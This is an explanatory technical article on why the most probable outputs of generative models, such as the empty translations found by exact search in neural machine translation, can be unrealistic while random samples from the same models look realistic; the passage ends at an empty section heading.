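# Sampling versus maximising a learned density: why the most probable outputs of generative models can be unrealistic

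## Densities, samples and modes in many dimensions

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs, sentences or protein sequences, how to produce new objects of the same kind. Most generative models do this by learning a probability distribution over possible objects. We can then sample from the model, which means drawing an object at random with the probability the model assigns to it, or search for the single most probable object, which statisticians call the mode. Surprisingly, the mode is often an empty sentence, a repeated phrase, a blur or a cartoon, while random draws from the same model look realistic. Part of the explanation is how probability is spread over objects with many parts, and part is the errors of learned models.

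### What a generative model learns

A model can assign a sentence an ordinary probability. When an image's pixels vary on a continuous scale, the probability of any one exact image is zero, so the model assigns it a density instead, which is a probability per unit of volume in the space of all possible images. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, that space has 12,288 dimensions, one for each number in the image. The word density can also be used for sentences, where it means probability.

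The standard way to train such a model is maximum likelihood, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out. Training adjusts the model until real examples have the highest possible average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the density the model gives them. This is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model:

KL = average over real data of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)]

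The average covers only real data. A model that gives zero density to things that occur incurs an infinite penalty, so training spreads probability over everything real. Training penalises density in the wrong places only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to one. If a model put 1 per cent of its probability on unrealistic outputs, the log-likelihood of each real example would fall by about 0.01. That drop is negligible for photographs, whose log-likelihoods run to tens of thousands.

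Three families of model matter most here, and each yields a likelihood in its own way.

Autoregressive models, which include most large language models, generate a sequence piece by piece. A neural network gives the probability of each piece conditioned on those before it, and the product is the exact probability of the whole:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Normalising flows turn simple noise, usually Gaussian, into data by an invertible map. Run in reverse, the map f takes an image x back to a noise vector f(x), and the likelihood is again exact:

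log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

Here p₀ is the density of the noise, and the determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks volume around x. As *STARFlow* (2025) explains, the first term rewards f for sending data to dense regions of the noise, and the second penalises f for shrinking volume too much to do so.

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. During training, a network sees real images with varying amounts of Gaussian noise added and learns to estimate the clean image. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves that this is equivalent to learning the score of the noisy images, meaning the gradient of their log density, which points towards nearby regions of higher density. The same learned scores also define a deterministic path from any image x to a noise vector x_T. If v is the velocity along that path, then

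log p(x) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ (divergence of v) dt

with the integral running along the path from image to noise. This is the flow formula in continuous form. In practice the answer is approximate, since the learned score, the numerical integration and the estimate of the divergence all add error. It is also slow. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, put the cost for 50,000 small images at more than three hours with an ordinary diffusion network.

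Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which *Image Generation Models* (2026) defines as the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of dimensions and by log 2. Lower is better, and a small difference on this scale can mean a large difference in density. On 64-by-64 images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, Guth and colleagues list 3.81 for Glow, a flow from 2018, and 2.99 for TarFlow, the flow that set a record in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024). Over 12,288 dimensions, the gap comes to about 10,000 bits, so TarFlow's density at an average test photograph is higher by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. These figures should be compared with caution, because differences in image preparation alone can change them by half a bit per dimension or more.

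### Sampling, searching and temperature

Lu contrasts sampling with optimisation by way of Langevin dynamics, a procedure that moves a point x through the space in tiny steps:

dx = ∇log p(x) dt + √2 dB

The first term moves the point uphill along the score, and the second adds fresh random noise. With both terms, the procedure is a sampler, because the point eventually visits each region in proportion to its probability under p. Without the noise, the point climbs to a nearby peak and stays there. If p has two well-separated peaks with half the probability near each, an optimiser may correctly return one of them, but a sampler has to visit both equally often.

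Sampling from an autoregressive model is easy, but finding its mode is hard because the most probable first word may not begin the most probable sentence. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60 per cent of the time and "Yes" 40 per cent of the time, and has ten equally likely ways to continue after "The" but only one after "Yes". Choosing the most probable first word leads to a sentence with a probability of 6 per cent. The mode begins with "Yes" and has a probability of 40 per cent.

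Temperature, T, is a setting that can move a sampler part of the way towards the mode. The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Values of T below 1 sharpen the distribution towards its probable outputs, and values above 1 flatten it. Language models apply this rule to each next piece separately, so as T approaches zero they take the most probable piece every time. As the "Yes" example shows, this may not find the most probable whole sequence.

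### A coin and a Gaussian

If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and is flipped 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. That sequence has probability 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷³⁷. Any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁹⁷¹. The all-heads sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times more probable than any one of these ordinary-looking sequences.

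Even so, nobody will ever see the all-heads sequence. It is only one sequence, while about 2⁹⁶⁶ sequences have exactly 600 heads, with a combined probability of 2.6 per cent. Sequences with between 560 and 640 heads account for 99 per cent of all draws. Bob Carpenter's 2017 case study for Stan, a statistical software project, simulates a smaller example with 100 trials and an 80 per cent chance of success in each. A sequence of 100 successes is about 10¹² times more probable than any given sequence with 80 successes, but the highest count in a million simulations was 96.

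The continuous counterpart is a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where each draw consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density depends only on the distance r from the centre and is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the mode is the centre. But r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it comes out close to 1,000, and r is close to 31.6. About 99 per cent of draws land between 29.8 and 33.4, where the density is around e⁵⁰⁰ times lower than at the centre.

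Samples fall far from the mode, despite the lower density there, because that region has much more volume. In 1000 dimensions, the volume within radius r grows as r¹⁰⁰⁰. Halving the radius from 31.6 multiplies the density by e³⁷⁵ but divides the enclosed volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁶⁹³. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian over images centred on a uniform grey image, which has the highest density but which samples never resemble.

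Lowering the temperature moves the draws closer to the mode. At T = 0.5, the coin gives about 692 heads in 1,000 flips and the Gaussian draws lie near radius 22. At T = 0.1, the coin gives about 983 heads and the Gaussian draws lie near radius 10.

### The typical set

Both examples fit one definition. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. The typical set contains every object x for which

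|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance that one chooses. For the coin, H is 971 bits and individual draws vary around it with a standard deviation of about 9 bits. The all-heads sequence, at 737 bits, is 26 standard deviations away. The centre of the Gaussian is 22 standard deviations from the average in the same sense. In both cases the log-likelihood is a sum of independent contributions, one for each flip or coordinate. With n contributions, the gap between the mode and the average grows in proportion to n, but the random variation grows only as √n. Given enough parts, nearly all samples fall in a narrow typical set and the mode lies well outside it.

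In few dimensions, samples are only weakly separated from the mode. Gelman (2020), in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, simulated draws from a 10-dimensional Gaussian. Their average log density was −14.18, compared with −9.19 at the mode. A band of log densities wide enough to hold 97 per cent of the draws reached the value at the mode.

A more serious limit concerns real images, whose pixels are far from independent. Guth and colleagues trained a network to compute image densities directly and applied it to 50,000 greyscale test photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The log-likelihoods did not cluster around an average, and the densities of the most and least probable photographs differed by a factor of about 10¹⁴'⁰⁰⁰. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities and dense textures the lowest. Both appear in the collection because the low-density kinds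 of image occupy a correspondingly larger volume. These estimates come from a learned model and could share a bias, but two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave almost identical values. The trade-off between density and volume still holds, but the thin shell of the Gaussian seems to be a poor model of photographs, which also complicates tests that flag unfamiliar images by their distance from the average.

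A mode can also be typical. If a coin lands heads 99.99 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, and it occurs in about 90 per cent of attempts. When one outcome has most of the probability, sampling and searching for the mode usually give the same result.

### Why a mode depends on coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the units of volume change. Suppose y is another description of x, related to it by an invertible function. The density of y is then

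p_Y(y) = p_X(x) × |det ∂x/∂y|

Normalising flows use this formula to compute likelihoods. If the function stretches some regions more than others, the determinant varies, and the density's highest point can move.

The lognormal distribution is the simplest example. Let x be a standard Gaussian number and let y = eˣ, which makes y lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Since ∂x/∂y = 1/y, the density of y is proportional to

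(1/y) × exp(−(ln y)²/2)

The derivative of the log-density of y is zero where ln y = −1, so the mode is y = 1/e, about 0.37. On the log scale, the mode is x = 0, which corresponds to y = 1. If one economist models incomes and another models the logarithms of the same incomes, they can agree on the probability of every event and still report different "most probable" incomes.

With 1,000 independent coordinates of this kind, the density on the original scale is e⁵⁰⁰ times higher at the point where every coordinate is 0.37 than at the point where every coordinate is 1, while on the log scale the second point has the higher density by the same factor. A suitable change of coordinates can even make a density flat, with no mode.

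Samples do not change in this way. Drawing x and computing eˣ gives the same distribution as drawing y directly, and either way about 51 per cent of values fall between 0.5 and 2. Gelman points out that a nonlinear change of coordinates does alter which points belong to the typical set. Discrete objects such as sentences do not have this problem, because they have probabilities but no volume, and relabelling them does not change those probabilities.

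### Three causes of a bad mode

A most probable output can therefore be unrealistic for three different reasons.

The first is an atypical mode. Even a perfectly accurate model can have a mode that lacks features nearly every real example has, just as the all-heads sequence lacks tails. Better training would not help, because the model's accuracy is not the problem. Whether such an output is bad depends on its use. A recording without its usual background hiss is also atypical, but it may be preferable for listening.

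The search may instead exploit approximation error, the difference between the learned density and the true one, in which case a better model should help. Training constrains a model mainly where there are data. On a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, Guth and colleagues show that a basic method learned an accurate score in regions with data and an inaccurate one elsewhere. A search can move outside the regions with data, and it keeps the candidate with the highest learned density, even if the model has greatly overestimated that density. A sampler reaches such a region only with the total probability that the model assigns to it.

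Finally, the mode may be an artefact of the coordinates. This can happen only with continuous objects such as images, and one can check for it by rewriting the distribution on another scale and seeing whether the mode corresponds to a different object.

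## Distributions whose true density is known

Nobody knows the true density of photographs or English sentences, so when a model's mode looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the data or the model is responsible. When researchers construct a distribution themselves, they know the exact probability of every object. They can then add an error of known size and work out how it affects both sampling and the search for the mode.

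### A small share of junk

Let p be the true distribution over some set of strings. Suppose a model has learned p perfectly, except that it gives a small share c of its probability to junk:

q(x) = (1 − c) × p(x) + c × junk(x)

Since q(x) is always at least (1 − c) × p(x), the KL divergence is at most −log(1 − c). For c = 0.001, this bound is about 0.001 nats (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

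Now suppose each genuine string has a probability near 2⁻⁵⁰, and the only junk string has a probability of 0.001, or about 2⁻¹⁰. The junk string is then about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, times more probable than any genuine string. A sampler produces it about once in a thousand draws, but a search for the mode returns it every time.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculated how much contamination a good mode can withstand. With N equally probable good texts and M equally probable bad ones, a bad text becomes the mode once

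c > 1 / (1 + N/M)

Suppose there are 10 bad outputs. The threshold is one third for a short sentence with 20 good translations, but 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts. No practical number of samples would reveal contamination that slight.

The mode is more likely to be a bad output when outputs are long, because the number of good ones usually grows exponentially with length. According to Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a bad output of probability c can become the mode once the entropy of the good outputs exceeds log(1/c). At one bit of entropy per word, which is a very low estimate, a bad output with a probability of one in a thousand can become the mode when texts are longer than about 10 words, and one with a probability of one in a trillion can do so when they are longer than about 40.

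Yoshida and colleagues stress that training data often already contain junk, in which case even a perfect model of those data has a bad mode. In Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems, about 0.39 per cent of the German–English pairs have a German text and an empty English one, according to the thesis. Better training on such data would only make the model reproduce the share of junk more accurately. The arithmetic is the same for junk in the data as for a model's own errors, but the remedy is to clean the data.

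Junk spread thinly over many strings has the opposite effect. If the model divides the same 0.1 per cent among 2⁶⁰ different strings, each gets a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁰, a million times less than a genuine string. The most probable output is then a genuine string, but about one sample in a thousand is still junk. Yoshida and colleagues give a more extreme example, a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10 per cent chance of a spelling error. The most probable story has no errors, but samples from a perfect model of these stories contain ten on average, and only about 3 in 100,000 contain none.

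Real language models probably spread some probability over unrealistic text, since their last layer gives every possible next word a probability above zero. *MixCE* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Hewitt and colleagues that treats a language model as the true distribution plus a nearly uniform smoothing term. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell found more direct evidence in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022). They trained a GPT-2 language model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its distribution as the true one, because the model gives the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it.

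On 500,000 fresh sentences, the new models' probabilities were too low on average, and the shortfall was largest for the rarest sentences. Thirty times as much training data reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. To find out which strings had received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues damaged sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. The model overestimated the probability of heavily damaged sentences, but they found no overestimation among the most probable genuine ones. This is only partly reassuring for searches for the most probable sentence, because a single badly overrated string is enough to replace the mode, and random damage to real sentences is unlikely to produce that string.

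### Choosing among errors

A search can also go wrong when no single error is remarkable. Suppose that n candidates are truly equally probable, and that the model's log-density for each is off by an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The search returns the candidate with the largest error, which for large n is close to

s × √(2 ln n)

For a million candidates and s = 1, this comes to 5.26 nats, which is somewhat too high. A more accurate approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 4.87 nats, so the model overstates the winner's density by a factor of about 130. The largest error always grows as the search widens, but slowly, reaching only about 5.7 nats for a hundred million candidates.

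A sampler picks each candidate with a frequency proportional to exp(error). The errors follow a bell curve proportional to exp(−error²/2s²). Multiplying this curve by exp(error) gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on s², so the average error of a sampled candidate is about s². With s = 1, the model typically overstates the density of a sampled candidate by a factor of about 2.7, whether there are a thousand candidates or a million.

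This advantage depends on errors of moderate size. Once s exceeds √(2 ln n), or about 5.3 for a million candidates, a few of the most overrated candidates hold most of the model's probability, so sampling gives nearly the same results as searching.

In the study of decisions, the same effect is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision maker estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good alternatives, the average shortfall is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54 times.

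Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the alternative with the highest estimate, A, is not underestimated on average. If B is the alternative that is truly best, A's estimate is at least as high as B's and A's true value is at most B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate is zero on average because B does not depend on the estimates, so A's must be zero or more on average.

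When all the alternatives are equally good, only the estimate is wrong, but when they differ, the search may also pick a worse one. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives whose true values lay one standard deviation apart, and the best one had the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. The expected disappointment in that case is 0.54 standard deviations, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), which replaced the 0.22 in the original paper. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the best alternative has the highest estimate 92 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.21.

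Correlated errors also weaken the curse. If two estimates are always too high or too low together, picking the higher one introduces no bias. A neural network's errors on similar strings are probably correlated, so a million strings may amount to far fewer independent candidates. Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing them, which an ordinary search for the mode does not do.

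For generative models, the larger danger is that errors vary in size and tend to be largest away from the data, where most possible objects lie. Suppose that, besides the million genuine candidates, there are a trillion unrealistic ones with a combined true probability of one in a million. Each unrealistic candidate is then 10¹² times less probable than a genuine one, a gap of 27.6 nats. Let the errors have s = 1 for the genuine candidates and s = 5 for the unrealistic ones. The largest error among the trillion is about 35 nats, so an unrealistic candidate almost always becomes the mode. The errors also raise the unrealistic candidates' combined share of samples from one in a million to about one in seven, but the other six in seven are still genuine.

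### What a small divergence guarantees

A general result lies behind the relative safety of sampling. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes:

TV(p, q) = maximum over all sets A of |p(A) − q(A)|

Pinsker's inequality links it to the KL divergence, measured in nats:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

The set A can be any class of bad output, such as empty strings or blurred images. If the KL divergence is 0.001 nats, a sampler produces that class at most 2.2 percentage points more often than it occurs in the real data. The true difference is often much smaller, and in the example with 0.1 per cent of junk it is at most 0.1 percentage points. For the million equally good candidates with s = 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats, so the inequality gives a bound of 50 percentage points, while the largest actual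 difference is about 38.

The argument also covers repetition, measured as the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) proved that a model's value for this probability differs from the true one by at most √KL. (Drawing two responses doubles the divergence, which cancels the 2 in Pinsker's inequality.) To test this, they trained 10,000 small language models on each of two synthetic languages with exactly known probabilities. The bound held in every context they evaluated. The models' outputs matched either more often or less often than the true distribution implied, depending on the language and the amount of training data.

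No comparable guarantee exists for the mode, because total variation distance measures how much probability is misplaced, and misplacing a tiny amount can create a new mode. If genuine strings have probabilities near 2⁻⁵⁰, a junk string with a slightly higher probability, about 10⁻¹⁵, becomes the mode. Ruling this out would require knowing that the total variation distance is below about 10⁻¹⁵.

Distributions dominated by one outcome are an exception. If the true mode has probability 0.9, every other outcome has at most 0.1, so any model whose total variation distance from the true distribution is below 0.4 has the same mode. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence below 0.32 nats guarantees this. A question with one short correct answer may come close to this case, but an open-ended request will not.

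For continuous objects such as images, the mode is an even less reliable guide to typical samples. Suppose a model places a billionth of its probability in a small ball in the space of 64-by-64 colour images. Halving the radius while keeping that probability fixed multiplies the average density inside the ball by 2¹²²⁸⁸. If the ball is small enough, the density there can exceed that of every real photograph, but only about a billionth of samples will fall inside it.

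The guarantee for sampling also has important gaps. One is that nobody can measure the KL divergence of a model of real data. A model's average loss on test data equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data, and the entropy is unknown. Comparing test losses therefore shows which of two models is closer to the true distribution, but not how close either one is.

The guarantee also limits only how often bad outputs occur, not how much harm each one does, so a small total variation distance is little reassurance when a single failure would be very harmful. If a harmful output has a true frequency of one in a billion and a model produces it once in a thousand draws, the total variation distance may still be only 0.001. Yet the output is a million times more common than it should be, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 draws is 63 per cent.

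In long sequences, errors accumulate. The KL divergence for a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so a model that is off by 0.001 nats per word is off by 1 nat over 1,000 words. Pinsker's inequality then allows a difference of 71 percentage points, and at 2,000 words it allows 100, which rules nothing out. The actual difference can also be large. A sampler that inserts a wrong word once in a thousand steps on average will do so at least once in 63 per cent of 1,000-word texts and in 86 per cent of 2,000-word texts. Yoshida and colleagues note that the usual ways of sampling text reduce such errors by lowering the temperature or excluding improbable words.

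### Where modes are lost

The calculations so far assume errors of a chosen form. In *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) trained networks on small artificial languages and checked whether each language's most probable sequences were also the most probable under the trained network. Each language had 7 symbols, one of which marked the end of a sequence, and no sequence was longer than 10 symbols. There were about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to rank all of them exactly.

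The researchers tracked the modes through four distributions, each derived from the one before. They drew a training set from the true distribution, and the frequencies in that set formed the empirical distribution. They then trained an LSTM, an older kind of autoregressive model, on the set to obtain the learned distribution. To form the decoded distribution, they used a decoding method to extract 500 sequences from the network and weighted them by their probabilities under the network.

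To compare two links in the chain, Kulikov and colleagues take the k most probable sequences of the earlier distribution and go down the ranking of the later one until all k have appeared. The number of sequences this takes is the mode recovery cost:

cost = smallest k′ such that the later top k′ contains the earlier top k

A perfect match has a cost of k. A cost of 5,000 for k = 200 means that 4,800 other sequences are mixed in with the 200 that should rank highest. A single badly ranked sequence can raise the cost sharply. The measure is also unusable if some of the sequences are missing from the later distribution, as often happens with only 500 decoded sequences, so for that last step the researchers counted how many of the top k appeared among the decoded sequences.

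Kulikov and colleagues used three kinds of true distribution. In the structured kind, a randomly initialised LSTM set the probabilities, so they followed regular patterns. In the unstructured kind, each sequence got a random probability unrelated to its content. The semi-structured kind was a weighted product of the two. They designed it to resemble real data, which mostly follow patterns but include exceptions, such as sequences that are far more common than the patterns alone would make them.

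Some modes were lost before training. With 100,000 training sequences, the top 200 were much harder to recover from the empirical distribution for the semi-structured language than for the other two. More data made recovery easier, but the largest sets in the study, with up to 10 million sequences, were almost as large as the space of possible sequences, and no real collection of text comes near that coverage.

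The effect of training depended on the language. On the structured language, the network sometimes recovered the true modes better than its training data did. It was the same type of network as the one that defined the language, and both favoured short sequences. On the unstructured language, the network memorised the sequences it had seen and recovered no others, so training hardly changed mode recovery. On the semi-structured language, training made mode recovery considerably worse, even for small k. A likely reason is that many of that language's top sequences rank highly because of exceptions, which a network can learn only one at a time. Kulikov and colleagues suspect that the mixture of regular and exceptional sequences makes learning difficult.

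For decoding, they compared sampling with beam search, which builds many sequences in parallel and keeps only the most probable partial ones at each step. Beam search found more of the network's modes than sampling did, but both methods did worst on the semi-structured language. After training on 500,000 sequences from that language, beam search recovered far fewer of the true modes than of the network's modes. After training on 5 million, it recovered more of the true modes than of the network's. When the network assigns its highest probabilities to the wrong sequences, a better search algorithm brings the output closer to the network's modes but not to the true ones.

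## Machine translation and the empty sentence

Real translation systems have far too many possible outputs for a computer to rank them all, as it could for the small artificial languages in the Kulikov study. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments, there are more possible 20-word translations than atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, nevertheless computed the exact mode of a neural machine translation (NMT) system for every sentence in a standard test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words.

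### Beam search and exact search

A neural translation system is an autoregressive model conditioned on a source sentence. The log-probability of a translation is the sum of one term for each word and one for an end-of-sentence symbol. An empty translation consists of that symbol alone, so its log-probability has only one term.

Translation systems usually look for a probable output with beam search. The search extends an empty beginning with each word in the vocabulary and keeps the k most probable results, where k is the beam size. It then repeats this step with the results it kept. Finished translations stay in the list without growing, and the search stops when the most probable entry is a finished one. A beam size of 1 gives greedy search, which takes the most probable next word every time. Beam search can miss the mode because it permanently drops any beginning that k others outrank,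 even one that would have led to the most probable sentence.

Exact search relies on the fact that a sentence's log-probability can only fall as the sentence grows, because each new token has a probability below 1 and therefore a negative log-probability. Suppose beam search has found a translation with a log-probability of −10. If another partial translation has already fallen to −11, none of its continuations can rise above −10, so the search can skip them all. Such a bound is admissible, meaning that it never rules out the best solution.

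Stahlberg and Byrne's algorithm starts with a lower bound on log-probability taken from beam search. It extends one partial translation as far as it can before trying the next, and abandons any that falls below the bound. Whenever a complete translation beats the bound, its log-probability becomes the new bound. When nothing is left to explore, the best translation found is the mode. The algorithm tries the end symbol first at every step, so the first complete translation is the empty one. If the empty translation is probable enough to beat the initial bound, the bound rises immediately and the search finishes sooner.

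### How often the mode is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne tested a Transformer, the type of neural network that most current language models use. They had it translate all 2,169 sentences of the English–German test set from WMT15, an annual translation competition, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
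|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search with a beam size of 100 took ten times as long as with a beam size of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6 per cent of sentences. The most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens (words or word fragments).

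Other types of network had the same problem. The most probable translation was empty for 47.7 per cent of sentences with an LSTM and for 25.8 per cent with a larger Transformer, which also had the best BLEU score under beam search. Yoshida and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a Chinese–English system and found that the most probable translation was empty for 57.7 per cent of sentences.

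### Why a wider beam can worsen translations

Practitioners had noticed before 2019 that translations often get worse as the beam gets wider, an effect they call the beam search curse. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) helps to explain it with figures from a German–English system. The system gave the end symbol an average log-probability of −9.41 in first position, where it produces an empty translation. That is about one chance in 12,000. The words of the human translation averaged −0.51 each, so a 20-word translation came to about −10.2, making it less probable than the empty one.

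A beam of 10 will normally drop the empty translation at the first step, because at least ten opening words are more probable. A beam of several hundred may keep it. Its log-probability then stays at −9.41 while the other candidates lose about half a nat with each word, so by the twentieth word the empty translation is more probable than they are. With a beam size of 512, Shi and colleagues got empty translations for 52.5 per cent of 200 test sentences.

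Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained four translation systems for *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. BLEU peaked at a beam size of 4 and dropped dramatically with wider beams. Narrow beams therefore work well partly because they fail to find the mode, a conclusion that Stahlberg and Byrne call highly unsatisfactory.

The main problem with these modes appears to be their length. Stahlberg and Byrne first excluded translations less than a quarter as long as the source, but many of the new modes were still only 30 to 50 per cent of its length. They then fixed the length at that of the human translation, using about half of the test set to limit computing time. The exact mode now scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length at up to 12 tokens and found that the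 modes were nearly always fluent when the length allowed a complete sentence.

A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of words. On the same half of the test set, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of beam search without normalisation. The division has no justification in probability theory.

### Label smoothing and the end symbol

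One possible cause is label smoothing, a common training technique meant to prevent overconfidence. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next word towards 1. With label smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9, and all other words in the vocabulary share the remaining 0.1 equally.

Shi and colleagues trained systems with and without it. From German to English, smoothing raised the share of empty translations from 43 to 52.5 per cent. It did so mainly by making normal translations less probable. Without smoothing, the words of the human translation averaged −0.40 instead of −0.51, so a 20-word translation scored −8.0 and beat the empty one, which scored −8.94. At these average rates, the empty translation overtakes the human one at about 22 words without smoothing and at about 18 with it. (The most probable full translation would hold out somewhat longer, since the human translation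 is rarely the one to which the system gives the highest probability.)

Label smoothing makes the problem worse but does not cause most of it. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar also trained their systems without smoothing, and wide beams still harmed the translations.

The end symbol's chance of coming first, one in 12,000, is more puzzling because it is surprisingly high. Shi and colleagues had removed every pair with an empty side from their training data, so an accurate system would have given it almost no chance. They suspected that the cause was using the same end symbol for sentences of every length. The network computes a word's probability from how well its current internal state matches a fixed list of numbers representing that word. Since the same list represents the end symbol at every position, training that makes the symbol probable after 15 or 25 words also makes it somewhat more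 probable at the start.

To test this, they gave each sentence length its own end symbol. The average log-probability of ending immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5 to 2.5 per cent. They also switched off label smoothing for the new symbols, but that alone can't account for the change, because the log-probability was −8.94 when they trained with no smoothing. Short translations still had a general advantage with the new symbols, and a beam of 512 produced translations only 74 per cent as long as the human ones.

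Shi and colleagues also removed English–German training pairs in which the German sentence had an unusual length given the length of the English one. When they kept only the most common half of the lengths, empty translations fell from 42.5 to 1 per cent. This fits their explanation that when the right length is hard to predict, a system gives some probability to lengths that never occurred in training. It may also explain why they found few empty translations between Japanese and Chinese, where the lengths in the training data were more predictable.

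In these systems, the most probable translation can be empty because of approximation error. The error involves so little probability that a sampler would produce an empty translation only about once in 12,000 draws.

### Empty lines in the training data

Europarl does contain empty translations, in the 0.39 per cent of German–English pairs that lack an English text. *Making the Most of your Model* works out how easily they could become the mode. Their share corresponds to

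−log₂(0.0039) ≈ 8 bits

Eight bits correspond to a probability of 1 in 256. If a sentence has more than 256 equally good translations, each one is less probable than the empty translation. A sentence has 256 translations if the translator can choose between two equally good words or word orders at eight points.

The true share of empty translations probably depends on the sentence. Half of the German texts without an English counterpart have at most 35 characters, so the share may be much lower for long sentences. But the empty translation can be the mode even if its share is very low. Suppose good translations of a long sentence are 500 characters long and contain only 0.04 bits of choice per character, which is one choice between two equally likely options every 25 characters. That makes 20 bits, or about a million equally likely good translations, so the empty one remains the mode unless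 its probability is below about one in a million.

Removing the empty lines may not be enough, because Europarl also contains translations that break off early, such as a German sentence meaning "And the lyrics continue:" paired with the single word "And". Yoshida argues in the thesis that a system trained on such pairs could reasonably generalise to translations that break off before the first word. This is a conjecture, and the experiment with separate end symbols suggests that the network's design also matters a great deal.

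The evidence is more direct for another kind of junk, copies of the source sentence. In a 2018 experiment that the thesis describes, Ott and colleagues added training pairs in which the "translation" was such a copy. When 1 per cent of the pairs were copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam size of 20. With 10 per cent, the accuracy of every search method except greedy search fell by more than half. By the same arithmetic as for empty lines, at 1 per cent a copy becomes the mode of a perfect model once a sentence has more than 100 equally probable translations.

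### The number of acceptable outputs

All of these explanations depend on probability being spread across many good translations. If they are right, the mode should be much better in a task with few acceptable outputs. Stahlberg and colleagues tested this by comparing translation with grammar correction, using the same type of network for both.

To measure how many outputs are acceptable, they took sentences for which several people had written an answer. They counted the word changes needed to turn one person's answer into another's, averaged this over all pairs, and divided by the average length. Translators' answers differed much more than correctors' did, and in both tasks answers differed more for longer sentences.

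Wide beams made translations worse, but the quality of grammar corrections levelled off at a beam size of about 10. Beyond that size, beam search found the mode for every test sentence in grammar correction. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20 per cent of sentences in each language pair.

In grammar correction, the most probable output held 40 per cent of the total probability on average. In translation, the 1,000 most probable outputs together held at least half of the total for only a tiny fraction of sentences. A junk output with a probability of one in a thousand could therefore easily become the mode in translation, but not in grammar correction.

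Grammar correction also differs from translation in that most of the output is copied from the input, so the network can infer roughly how long the output should be. Comparing the two tasks therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of acceptable outputs. Within translation, sentences on which human translators disagreed more tended to have their probability spread more thinly, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between disagreement and the share of probability held by the top 100 outputs. Disagreement was more weakly correlated with greedy search missing the mode, at 0.24.

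In Yoshida and colleagues' Chinese–English system, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, yet the empty translation was more often the most probable output. This happened because the probability of any one good translation falls roughly exponentially with length, while the probability of the empty translation fell much more slowly.

### What a thousand samples contain

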